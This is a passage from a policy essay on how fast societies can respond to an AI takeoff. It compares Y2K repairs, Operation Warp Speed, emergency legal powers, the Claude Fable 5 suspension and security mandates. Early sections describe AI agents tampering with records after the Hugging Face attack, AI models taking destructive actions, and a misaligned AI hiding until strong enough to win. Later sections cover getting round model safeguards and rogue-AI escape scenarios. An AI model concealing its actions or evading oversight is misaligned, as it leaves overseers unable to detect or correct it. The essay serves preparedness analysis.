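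The time between a frightening event and an irreversible one could also shrink. Suppose the efficiency of AI software has to double three times before AI that can cause the first can cause the second. At the recent pace of one doubling every seven and a half months, that leaves almost two years to respond. At the end of the same 13-month takeoff, the last three doublings take about six weeks. A company that took as long to disclose an incident as OpenAI did with the Australian portal would announce it after the takeoff had ended.

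A misaligned AI that understood its situation might also behave well until it was strong enough to win, because an early failure would alert people and lead to restrictions. Investigators uncovered the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents that carried it out had tried to tamper with the records of what they had done, so concealment is already a realistic concern.

California's report would let the state cap automated AI research once that research created a material risk of catastrophe. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign document, calls for the cap immediately, because it may be too late by the time the danger is clear. This argument is strongest if takeoff is fast and hard to see from outside. If takeoff is slow, an early cap would give up useful research to avoid a danger that officials would have had time to notice.

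The main reply is that weaker or less careful systems will probably fail first, and visibly. The incidents of 2026 support this, because they came before any known takeoff, involved four leading companies and exposed agents that could hack but were poor at avoiding detection. They also led to some action, including OpenAI's pause and the promised audits. An Anthropic researcher's resignation served as a warning too. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse reports that senators from both parties were working in September on a safety bill prompted largely by that resignation.

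Small warnings have helped in other fields. In 2015 an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS killed 38 people in South Korea. The government then changed its rules so that it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and in early 2020 it had a COVID-19 test in use within weeks. But South Korea had almost five years between the two outbreaks.

Repeated small incidents could also fail to bring better protection. People may get used to them, as Downs's cycle suggests, or companies may train away the visible misbehaviour without fixing its cause. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to take destructive actions like those in its October disclosure. Outsiders would need access to the models to tell whether the problem has shrunk or only become harder to see.

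## Emergency mobilisation: Y2K and Operation Warp Speed

Defence can go much faster once the people with money and authority believe in the threat. In the late 1990s, governments and companies fixed Y2K bugs in computers around the world before the immovable deadline of 1 January 2000. In 2020, the United States authorised a COVID-19 vaccine 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Both efforts had advantages that defenders might lack in an AI takeoff.

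### Two-digit years

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s usually stored years as two digits because computer storage was expensive. In 1999, a program calculating the age of a child born in 1995 subtracted 95 from 99 and correctly got four. In 2000, it had to subtract 95 from 0. This problem became known as Y2K or the millennium bug. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes how payroll software at Berlin's German Opera read the new year as 1900, calculated that a child born in 1995 was 95, and denied the parents a family subsidy. Martyn Thomas had led the consultancy Deloitte's international work on Y2K.

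Clocks inside machinery could fail too. In a 1997 test, Chrysler set the clocks at one plant forward to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out.

The most reliable repair was to store years as four digits, which meant changing every program and file that exchanged dates. A cheaper method, windowing, left the data unchanged and made the program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, for example. It worked only until the window ended, and Thomas writes that nobody knows how many such systems remain.

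### Warnings and repairs

The American computer scientist Bob Bemer described the Y2K flaw in print in 1971. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999), a computer security researcher at Cambridge, recalls working in 1986 for a bank that was moving its accounts to new software. His boss warned that the software would start to fail in 1999. Senior managers replied that the board had approved the plan and that they would tolerate no opposition. The boss resigned, and the bank later spent a fortune on repairs.

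Awareness of the Y2K problem spread slowly from technicians to the people who controlled budgets. In a British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995, 70% of computing managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15% of senior managers. Only 8% of the organisations had carried out a full audit.

The US government was also slow at first. The dates in the table come from GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by Congress's audit agency.

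| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 1995 | First meeting of a federal working group |
| April 1996 | First hearing in Congress |
| May 1997 | First count finds 21% of critical federal systems ready |
| February 1998 | President Clinton creates a council to coordinate the work |
| October 1998 | Congress votes $3.35 billion in emergency money |
| March 1999 | 13 of 24 major agencies meet the government's own deadline |
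| December 1999 | 99.9% of critical federal systems ready |

Agencies raised the share of their critical systems that were ready for Y2K from 21% to 99.9% in 31 months. On the logistic curve, that is a growth rate *k* of about 3.2 a year, seven times the rate at which encrypted web pages spread. At that speed, a measure would go from 10% to 90% coverage in about 17 months. However, agencies reported their own progress, and the count covered only systems they had classed as critical, so they could postpone repairs to the rest.

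Much of the pressure came from publicity about which agencies were behind. The White House budget office sorted the 24 agencies into three groups, and in 1997 found that only eight were making enough progress. The others later had to report monthly, and the Vice President met the leaders of those furthest behind. A House subcommittee gave agencies letter grades, which the Department of Energy said got its senior managers' attention.

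Auditors warned private companies that they might not approve the accounts of a business whose computers could fail. Visa prepared to fine banks each month until their card terminals accepted cards that expired in 2000. Companies were reluctant to share what they knew for fear of lawsuits, so Congress limited their liability for statements made in good faith.

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites estimates that the Y2K effort cost $100 billion to $225 billion in the United States and $320 billion to $500 billion worldwide. Even the lowest US estimate was about 1% of annual GDP.

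### Whether the work was necessary

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued about the reason ever since. In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2004) argues that most of the money spent on preparing for Y2K was wasted. He points out that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and that Eastern European countries did almost nothing, yet none of them suffered serious failures. Most small businesses also did little. He thinks organisations should have repaired a few critical systems in advance and fixed everything else when it broke.

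Anderson had found support for this view before 2000. British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending more than £100 million each, while similar firms in South Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, were doing nothing. He also examined the systems at Cambridge University, which included hospital departments, laboratories and an aerial photography unit. None of the flaws found there would have seriously disrupted the university's work if ignored until January 2000. In 1996, Anderson had been worried enough to buy a country house with a wood stove and a well, partly in case of unrest.

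Thomas replies that late starters benefited from other people's work, because suppliers had already corrected their products and automatic tools had cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few cents. The Senate committee adds that multinational companies repaired their systems in countries that had done little, and that many organisations simply set their clocks back, which postponed the problem without removing the flaw. Italy also did some work of its own, spending about $97 per telephone line on Y2K in 1999, compared with $195 in the United States and $38 in Venezuela. Researchers used telephone lines as a rough measure of how much each country relied on computers.

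Quiggin replies that if copying others worked so well, Australia should have done it too. This is persuasive for one country but not for all of them at once, because somebody had to pay for the tools and the corrected products. His case is stronger on machinery. In late 1998 experts expected 2% to 3% of the chips inside equipment to fail, but tests a year later gave a figure of 0.001%. Much of the checking of lifts and microwave ovens was therefore unnecessary.

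Fixing systems only after they break also depends on someone noticing the failure. From January 2000, a computer system used by nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome test results. The hospitals learned of the error only after a health visitor noticed an unusual number of affected babies. This problem could be worse for defences against a misaligned AI, since the AI would have reason to hide the failure.

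Quiggin and his critics agree that the most critical systems needed repair. In his later essay *Y2K*, Quiggin accepts that the effort succeeded for large organisations that relied on correct dates. They disagree mainly about how much to spend on everything else. Nobody ran a careful evaluation afterwards, so the share of spending that was wasted is unknown.

He also explains why so few people argued for spending less. A manager who did nothing and suffered a failure could expect blame and a lawsuit, while one who overspent could say the precautions had worked. The incentives may be reversed for an AI takeover, because few managers expect to be sued for failing to prepare for it.

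### Eleven months to a vaccine

Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Two days later the US National Institutes of Health and Moderna had settled on a vaccine design, and the first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March. Large trials of this vaccine and of another by Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech began on 27 July. Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December and the United States on 11 December. The previous record for developing a vaccine against a new target, set by the mumps vaccine in the 1960s, was about four years.

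The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, aiming to deliver 300 million vaccine doses, with the first available by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at GSK, directed the science, and General Gustave Perna directed the logistics. The programme's budget grew from almost $10 billion to about $18 billion by the end of 2020.

Warp Speed worked mainly by starting steps before earlier ones had finished. Companies normally wait for the results of a small trial before paying for a large one, and wait for approval before making millions of doses. The table uses rounded, illustrative times.

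| Step | Length | Months, one after another | Months, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and laboratory tests | 2 months | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| Small trials | 5 months | 2–7 | 2–7 |
| Large trial | 5 months | 7–12 | 5–10 |
| Regulator's review | 1 month | 12–13 | 10–11 |
| Factory preparation and first doses | 8 months | 13–21 | 3–11 |

Every step takes as long as before, but the total falls from 21 months to 11. Most of the time saved comes from starting manufacture at month 3, before anyone knows whether the vaccine works.

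Money spent on manufacturing a vaccine before approval is lost if the vaccine fails. Suppose early manufacture costs $2 billion and the vaccine has a one-in-three chance of working. The expected loss is about $1.3 billion, in exchange for a one-in-three chance of having the vaccine eight months sooner than if the factory had waited for approval. Early manufacture is worthwhile if each month saved is worth more than $500 million, and the pandemic was costing the United States far more than that every month.

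Warp Speed also reduced its risk by backing six vaccines of three types. If each had a one-in-three chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would work would have been 91%. The real chance was probably lower, because all six trained the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus. Four of the six eventually received US authorisation, but only two were ready in 2020.

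The US government took on much of the financial risk. It paid for most of Moderna's development and ordered doses before the trial results were in. Pfizer took no American development money, but in July 2020 it signed a contract to sell the government 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if regulators authorised them. Doses made early could also be lost to ordinary manufacturing errors. In early 2021 a Baltimore factory making two vaccines contaminated about 15 million doses' worth of one with an ingredient of the other.

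### The years before and after

Scientists could design the vaccine in two days because they had already done the hardest research. Moderna and Pfizer used mRNA, a molecule that instructs cells to make a protein. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had found a chemical change that kept it from provoking a harmful immune reaction. Researchers studying MERS had also learned how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system, in work published in 2017. If an adoption lag starts when a measure is first usable, the 11 months came before the lag.

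Money and urgency accomplish much less without prior groundwork. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than forty years later, no vaccine has been licensed. Reliably controlling very capable AI may be more like developing an AIDS vaccine than a COVID-19 vaccine.

The speed of large trials also depended on how widely the virus was spreading. Pfizer's trial had about 44,000 volunteers, but its final analysis had to wait until 170 of them had fallen ill with Covid-19. The autumn wave of infections produced those cases quickly. If the virus had been rarer, the trial would have taken longer, however much the government spent.

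Vaccinating the population also took many months after authorisation. American officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020 but reached about three million. Warp Speed had manufactured vaccines while trials were still under way, but states received most of their funding for giving injections only after Congress approved it in late December. Half the population was fully vaccinated by early August 2021, almost 19 months after scientists published the genome. If a takeoff had begun on the day of publication and lasted 13 months, the vaccine would have been authorised two months before the takeoff ended, but most people would not have received it in time.

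Poor countries waited much longer for vaccines. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and India restricted exports in the spring of 2021 to deal with its own epidemic. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to ship two billion doses in 2021 but shipped fewer than one billion. At the end of that year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, and a year later the share was still about a quarter.

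### The test that failed

Despite the urgency, the first COVID-19 test in the United States was faulty. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it on 4 February 2020. Within days, state laboratories reported that one of its three components gave false results. Investigators later concluded that the CDC had probably contaminated the kits while making them.

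No substitute for the CDC's test was ready. University and hospital laboratories could normally use tests they had developed themselves, but the emergency declaration meant they needed the FDA's authorisation first. The FDA relaxed this rule on 29 February, 25 days after authorising the CDC's test. If infections doubled every four days, they would have grown about 76-fold in that time. By 1 March the CDC had tested about 500 people, while South Korea, with a sixth of the population, had tested nearly 100,000.

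American COVID-19 testing did not need a scientific breakthrough, because German researchers had published a working test in mid-January 2020 and many American laboratories had the equipment. But the CDC made the kits, the FDA decided who else could make them, and nobody was in charge of the whole testing effort until the government appointed a coordinator in March. The government had also relied on a single test, whereas Operation Warp Speed later backed six vaccines.

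The shortage of tests also made the emergency look smaller and less urgent than it was. Officials saw few cases partly because they were testing few people. AI companies and governments could similarly underestimate an AI takeoff if they had no reliable way to measure how much AI research AI systems were doing, or how fast those systems were improving.

### Which conditions a takeoff would meet

| Condition | Y2K | Warp Speed | Early US testing | AI takeoff |
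|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed or visible deadline | Exact date | No date, but rising deaths | Spread mostly hidden | No date, and perhaps little visible harm |
| Known technical remedy | Yes | Largely | Yes | For some threats |
| Money without a budget fight | From late 1998 | Yes | Money was not the main obstacle | Not yet |
| One accountable owner | From February 1998 | Yes | No | No |

The Australian Treasury observed at the time that companies could plan for Y2K because its timing was "known precisely", according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. Governments could set their own deadlines for defences against a takeoff, such as grid spares or DNA screening, but these would be easy to miss. Only 13 of 24 US federal agencies met the March 1999 target for Y2K, and the rest still had nine months before the real deadline. A missed target for grid spares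 or DNA screening would not be followed by a fixed date that forced governments to finish. In 2020 the daily count of deaths created some of the urgency that a fixed date would have, but a takeoff might produce no such count until it was nearly over.

Defenders know how to fix many of the weaknesses that a hostile AI could use, for example by patching software, screening DNA orders and insulating power stations. Finding out whether the fixes were good enough would be harder. Y2K engineers could set a clock forward and watch what broke, but nobody can test a power grid against an AI system that doesn't exist yet. The closest available test is to attack a safe copy of the grid's computers with the best current models.

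Backing several candidates also works less well when the form of the threat is uncertain. One successful vaccine was enough, but defence against an attacker that can choose between software, biology and the grid depends more on the weakest defence. If six defences each had an independent 90% chance of being ready, the chance that all six would be ready would be about 53%.

Emergency money would probably arrive late. Congress voted its emergency Y2K funds only 14 months before the deadline, and the vaccine money came after the pandemic had closed much of the economy. The reasoning behind early vaccine manufacture also applies to buying a spare transformer, because the buyer risks wasting money to save time. But the purchase is harder to defend when officials disagree about whether the emergency will happen. Success may not make the next purchase easier. In a survey of 1,750 computing professionals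 and consumers after the date change, 63% thought Y2K had been mostly hype.

Appointing an owner is the easiest condition to meet in advance, since it requires few resources. According to a 1999 U.S. Senate report, Senator Bennett asked for a Y2K "czar" in November 1997, and President Clinton created the council three months later. Its chairman, John Koskinen, jokes in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020) that he may have been the only person willing to take the job. He had almost 23 months before the deadline, ten months more than the entire takeoff in the growth-law example.

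Koskinen could not order private companies to repair their systems, but he rarely needed to, because a company whose payroll failed would suffer first. DNA suppliers and small software projects have less to lose from their own weaknesses, so a coordinator for takeoff defences would need more money or legal power than he had. The threat would also keep changing. The White House budget office told GAO that Y2K had been much simpler than computer security because the Y2K problem did not keep changing. In May 1998, three months after creating the Y2K council, the Clinton administration gave itself five years to develop the ability to protect the country's critical infrastructure, including from cyberattacks. That deadline passed in 2003, and attackers still break into utilities, hospitals and government agencies.

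## Stockpiles, standing capacity and powers granted in advance

Emergency efforts such as Operation Warp Speed shorten an adoption lag by overlapping its stages, but preparation can remove a stage entirely. A spare transformer in a warehouse removes the wait for a factory to build one, and a legal power granted in advance removes the wait for a legislature. *L* is then only the time it takes to notice the emergency, decide and deliver. If a transformer takes three years to build and a month to move, a spare that fits cuts the lag from 37 months to one.

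### American emergency instruments

A pre-authorised power is a legal power that a government receives in advance for use in an emergency. Most of the instruments in the table include one.

| Instrument | Legal basis | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic National Stockpile | Public Health Service Act, section 319F-2 | Health secretary's decision, in an actual or potential emergency |
| Emergency use authorisation | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 564 | Health secretary's declaration, then an FDA decision on each product |
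| Defense Production Act | Act of 1950 | President's finding that national defence requires it |
| Grid security emergency orders | Federal Power Act, section 215A | President's written declaration |
| CISA emergency directives | Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 | Serious threat to federal agencies' computers |
| Stock-market circuit breakers | Exchange rules approved by the Securities and Exchange Commission | S&P 500 share index falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day |

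The Strategic National Stockpile holds medicines, vaccines and equipment, some of them packed so they can reach any part of the country within 12 hours. On 11 September 2001, the first package reached New York in about seven hours.

An emergency use authorisation lets people use an unapproved medical product if it may work, its likely benefits outweigh its risks and no adequate approved alternative exists. Pfizer applied for one on 20 November 2020 for its COVID-19 vaccine and received it 21 days later. Full approval came the following August. Deciding on less evidence also leads to mistakes. In March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for COVID-19 patients, then withdrew the authorisation in June because the drug was unlikely to work.

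Under the Defense Production Act, the president can move government orders to the front of a factory's queue and pay to expand production. The Trump administration used it in March 2020 to make General Motors build ventilators, and the company had delivered 30,000 by early September. GM had already begun preparing, so the law was not the only reason for those deliveries. The same power could put a utility's transformer order ahead of a data centre's, though the factory would not produce transformers any faster.

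The grid power is broader. Once the president declares a grid security emergency, the Energy Secretary can order utilities, without notice or a hearing, to take protective measures. Each order expires after 15 days unless the Secretary renews it. No president had publicly declared such an emergency by the end of 2025. The Energy Department has instead relied on an older power over electricity shortages, section 202(c) of the same act. On 14 February 2021, as the Texas freeze set in, ERCOT asked for permission to let power stations exceed their pollution limits and got it the same day, but the order could not restart stations that had frozen.

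CISA's emergency directives bind only civilian federal agencies. On 13 December 2020, the day the SolarWinds attack came to light, CISA ordered those agencies to disconnect the affected software and report back by noon the next day. The attackers had begun distributing their malicious update in March. Because CISA already had the power to issue the order, it could decide with almost no delay, but the attack had gone undetected for nine months.

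### Triggers that need no decision

A circuit breaker works automatically, whereas the other instruments in the table require a person to act. When the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, the exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes. They halt it again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. On 9 March 2020 the first halt came four minutes after the market opened.

The exchanges introduced the rule after the crash of October 1987, with thresholds set in points on the Dow Jones index instead of percentages. By October 1997 share prices had risen so much that a fall of about 7% was enough to close the market early, and regulators switched to percentages the next year. China's version began on 4 January 2016, with halts at 5% and 7%, and lasted four days. Traders who feared being locked in appear to have sold faster as prices neared a threshold. Regulators suspended the rule after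 the market closed early twice, once within half an hour of opening.

Circuit breakers suit stock markets because everyone can see the price, it changes by the second and a 15-minute halt does little harm. AI research has no comparable public measure. Automatic triggers are more practical inside a company, where software can watch what each agent does. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends that developers write down their response to defined scenarios in advance, build systems that enforce it automatically and be able to stop an agent's activity quickly. It also recommends that they assume agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in the controls.

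### A vaccine in 100 days

The 100 Days Mission, which Britain proposed to the G7 in 2021, applies the same reasoning to pandemics. It aims to have safe and effective tests, treatments and vaccines ready to deploy within 100 days of the World Health Organization declaring an international emergency. For COVID-19, Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine 326 days after the genome was published.

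To save the other 226 days, most of the work would have to be done before an outbreak. Researchers would develop prototype vaccines for each family of dangerous viruses, governments would reserve factories, and hospitals would agree on trial plans. Two outbreaks in Uganda of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, show how much time this can save. In 2022, trial doses arrived 79 days after the government declared the outbreak, when there were no longer enough cases for a trial. In 2025, doses were already in Kampala, and vaccination began four days after the declaration. The 2025 outbreak was too small to show whether the vaccine worked.

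The mission's secretariat has found in its annual progress reports that treatments and tests lag behind vaccines. That gap is serious, as the American testing failure of 2020 showed. The target also covers only the time up to authorisation, which comes before most of the manufacturing and vaccination.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government has already used an existing power to take an AI model off the market. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon's chief executive then told senior officials that his researchers had got the model to produce information useful for cyberattacks, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.

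Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check every user's nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs an export licence for a particular item. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. S&P Global reports that the letters need no formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments, which helps explain the speed.

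Applying the power to an AI model was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds, one for emerging technologies essential to national security and one for exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The Commerce Department had not previously treated remote use of software as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis novel and uncertain because users receive the model's answers but not the model itself. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

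The government partly relaxed the order on 26 June and withdrew it on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the department kept the right to reimpose the order but set no criteria for doing so and offered no appeal.

Whether there was an emergency is disputed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way round the safeguards, and that other public models could find the same flaws. The White House adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem or remove the model. A Commerce official said the department had relied on its own assessment of the risks. The letter gave no details, so outsiders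 can't check that assessment.

The order's scope matters more than its merits for the risk of a takeover, because the order would not have stopped Anthropic's American employees from running the models inside the company, where a takeoff would begin.

### Powers over AI in late 2026

Several other governments have powers over AI models or are considering them.

| Power | Trigger | What it reaches | Status |
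|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious, substantiated concern about a large-scale risk after an evaluation | Models on the EU market | Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | A company's AI development | Bill in Congress |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A reported incident outside structured testing | Systems that companies offer to others | Bill in Congress |
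| California's recommendations | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or serious risk of loss of control | Models of large developers | Needs legislation |

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from makers of general-purpose AI models, test the models, require safeguards and have a model withdrawn. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the procedure requires gathering evidence first, and the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

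The FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict development itself, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that took more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day, Broadband Breakfast reports.

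California's proposal has the most detailed limits. An order would take effect at once, but the company could ask a court to block it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift it once the danger passed. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that companies would need verified procedures for shutting their models down. Without those procedures, a company could take days to carry out an order issued in minutes.

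Current laws mostly require reports. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which the recommendations would cut to 48 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The EU's voluntary code of practice allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. In the growth-law example with *r* = 1.5, the tenth doubling of software efficiency takes 11 days, so a company could meet California's current deadline and still report after the takeoff had ended.

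The federal government has a coordinating body but has given it no new powers. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October, and it adopted its charter on the 15th, which started a 120-day deadline for its report, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. One of the force's leaders is building a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents early, but the force did not discuss new rules at its first official meeting. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) describes the force's task as improving the response under existing authorities.

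On 25 September, the United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Each government could use such a channel to find out whether the other was dealing with an accident or preparing an attack, provided the other answered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

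### Plans for an AI emergency

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, examines whether the US government could detect and respond to AI threats in time. Its three scenarios are an AI system escaping human control, people using AI for cyberattacks, and people using AI for biological weapons. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that companies and governments agree in advance on warning signs and on who must alert whom.

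*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Peter Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what a government would need to stop dangerous AI work, including knowledge of where the advanced chips are and the ability to restrict how their owners use them. If a government started looking for the chips only after an alarm, the search would add to its lag.

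The options are much worse once an AI has spread. Another 2025 RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers shutting down the internet worldwide, destroying electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions and releasing specialised software to hunt the AI. It concludes that these might not work and could do enormous damage. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, still want the new task force to prepare a final defence. The RAND analysis is a strong reason to spend more on the earlier steps, which are cheaper and leave the rest of society running.

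### Why stocks and spare factories decay

During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the Strategic National Stockpile sent out about 85 million N95 masks, which the government never fully replaced. In early March 2020 the stockpile had about 12 million usable ones, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion. More than 2,000 of its ventilators were also out of service because a maintenance contract had lapsed.

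Factories kept on standby can decay too. In 2012 the health department contracted a Baltimore factory to stay ready for a pandemic, and in 2021 the factory contaminated vaccine doses.

Regular use prevents much of this. Hospitals can draw on a stock every month and refill it so that nothing expires, and a factory that makes some product every year keeps its trained staff. Automatic software updates are a good example of standing capacity because companies send patches through them all the time and so quickly find out when the system fails.

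### What idle capacity costs

Holding a spare is worthwhile if its yearly cost *h* is less than the loss it prevents in an average year:

*h* < *p* · *w* · *D* · *M*.

Here *p* is the yearly chance of needing the spare, *w* is the chance that it works, *D* is the number of months of delay it saves, and *M* is the cost of each month of delay.

Suppose a spare transformer costs $1 million a year in interest, storage and testing. It saves 35 months of waiting, and each month without it costs the region $5 million. A spare that is sure to work prevents a loss of $175 million, so it pays for itself if the chance of needing it is above about 0.6% a year. If neglect has reduced the chance that it works to 50%, the threshold rises to about 1.1%.

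The utility would set a higher threshold because it bears only part of the loss. If it pays a tenth of the cost of a blackout, it will buy a reliable spare only if the chance of a blackout is at least 5.7%.

The formula also treats waiting as a delay, which understates the value of preparing for a fast takeoff. A transformer ordered at the start of a 13-month takeoff would arrive almost two years after it ended. Waiting would then mean having no spare during the takeoff, so the formula should use the whole harm a spare could have prevented instead of *D* · *M*.

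### Powers that outlast their emergencies

Emergency powers take little to maintain, but governments may use them for other purposes or never give them up. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and presidents have renewed it every year since. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) explains that Senator Sanders's declaration had no legal force because only a president can declare a national emergency.

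In May 2025, eight days before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, the Energy Department used its authority over electricity shortages to keep it open. The order ran for 90 days, and the department then kept renewing it. The plant's owner put the net cost at about $80 million by the end of September. In a similar case, the Commerce Department applied a rule about foreign military intelligence to every foreign user of Fable 5.

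Time limits and courts can reduce the danger. Grid security orders expire after 15 days, so the Secretary must decide again twice a month, although the Iran emergency shows that renewal can become routine. Court review, as California proposes, is harder to turn into a formality. Anthropic itself said in June that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. A precise law would also have served the government better, because officials who stretch their powers risk losing in court during an emergency.

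### False alarms and alarms that never sound

A government that waits for certainty will act too late, so it has to accept some false alarms. If suspending a model costs $1 billion and a real emergency would cost $1 trillion, then on expected cost alone officials should act whenever the chance of a real emergency is above one in a thousand. But if they acted at that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 suspensions would be mistakes, and companies and courts would stop cooperating long before a real emergency.

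Less disruptive first steps help with this problem. Officials could pause a single training run for two days on weak evidence and reserve a full shutdown for strong evidence. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading for 15 minutes before they consider closing for the day.

Officials may also make the opposite error and fail to recognise an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary on the recent proposals, warns that a shutdown power is hard to use if nobody knows what evidence triggers it or has tested the procedure. Officials would have to judge whether there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" using information from the company they might shut down. Participants in a government workshop also warned that AI agents' failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

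CalMatters reports that one of California's recommendations would require companies to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. That figure could be a more measurable trigger. A state could set a limit on it in advance and require a pause when a company crossed the limit, without having to prove that a catastrophe was near. Companies would have a reason to misclassify the work, so auditors would need to check the figure. The limit would also need regular revision, as the stock exchanges learned in 1997.

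## Mandates, procurement rules, liability and insurance

Governments can use emergency powers to take an AI model off the market within hours, but hardening needs thousands or millions of owners to install protection that many would rather not pay for. Governments can order them to install it, and large customers, courts, insurers and the companies behind widely used software can also push them to. Each form of pressure has its own lag, because someone has to create it before any owner responds.

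### Direct mandates

On 3 November 2021 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which orders US civilian agencies to fix every flaw on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Agencies had two weeks to fix most new flaws and six months for those identified before 2021. When Log4Shell became public that December, CISA listed it almost immediately and set a deadline of 24 December.

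Two years later, CISA reported that the share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% at federal agencies. At organisations that used its scanning service but didn't have to comply, the share fell by 31%. The gap suggests that the deadlines made a difference, and the smaller fall suggests that the list itself helps by showing everyone which flaws to fix first. In 2024 Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for weak systems, found that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix listed flaws and 621 days to fix others. Federal agencies were over 50% more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's deadlines.

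CISA could act quickly because it already had the power to issue such directives. European bank supervisors recently used existing powers in a similar way. According to Maples Group's *Ireland Update* (2026), the EU's systemic risk board warned on 25 June that advanced AI models threatened the financial system. Twelve days later the European Central Bank told the largest banks to submit action plans by 31 October, with faster patching among the priorities. The plans were due about four months after the warning, but carrying them out will take longer.

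A mandate that needs a new law takes years. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers almost every product with software in it. The law came into force in December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. From 11 December 2027, new products must have no known exploitable flaws when they go on sale, and manufacturers must normally provide security updates for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

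The rules will take full effect more than five years after they were proposed, and even then the design requirements will cover only products that go on sale after the deadline or that their makers substantially change. The reporting duty also covers older products, so authorities will learn about flaws in devices that nobody has to redesign. Britain is further behind. According to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), the British government said in October that it might strengthen a cyber security bill still before Parliament.

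### Procurement

A government can also make security a condition of selling to it. NSTM-6 does this for synthetic DNA, and the US defence department does it through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC).

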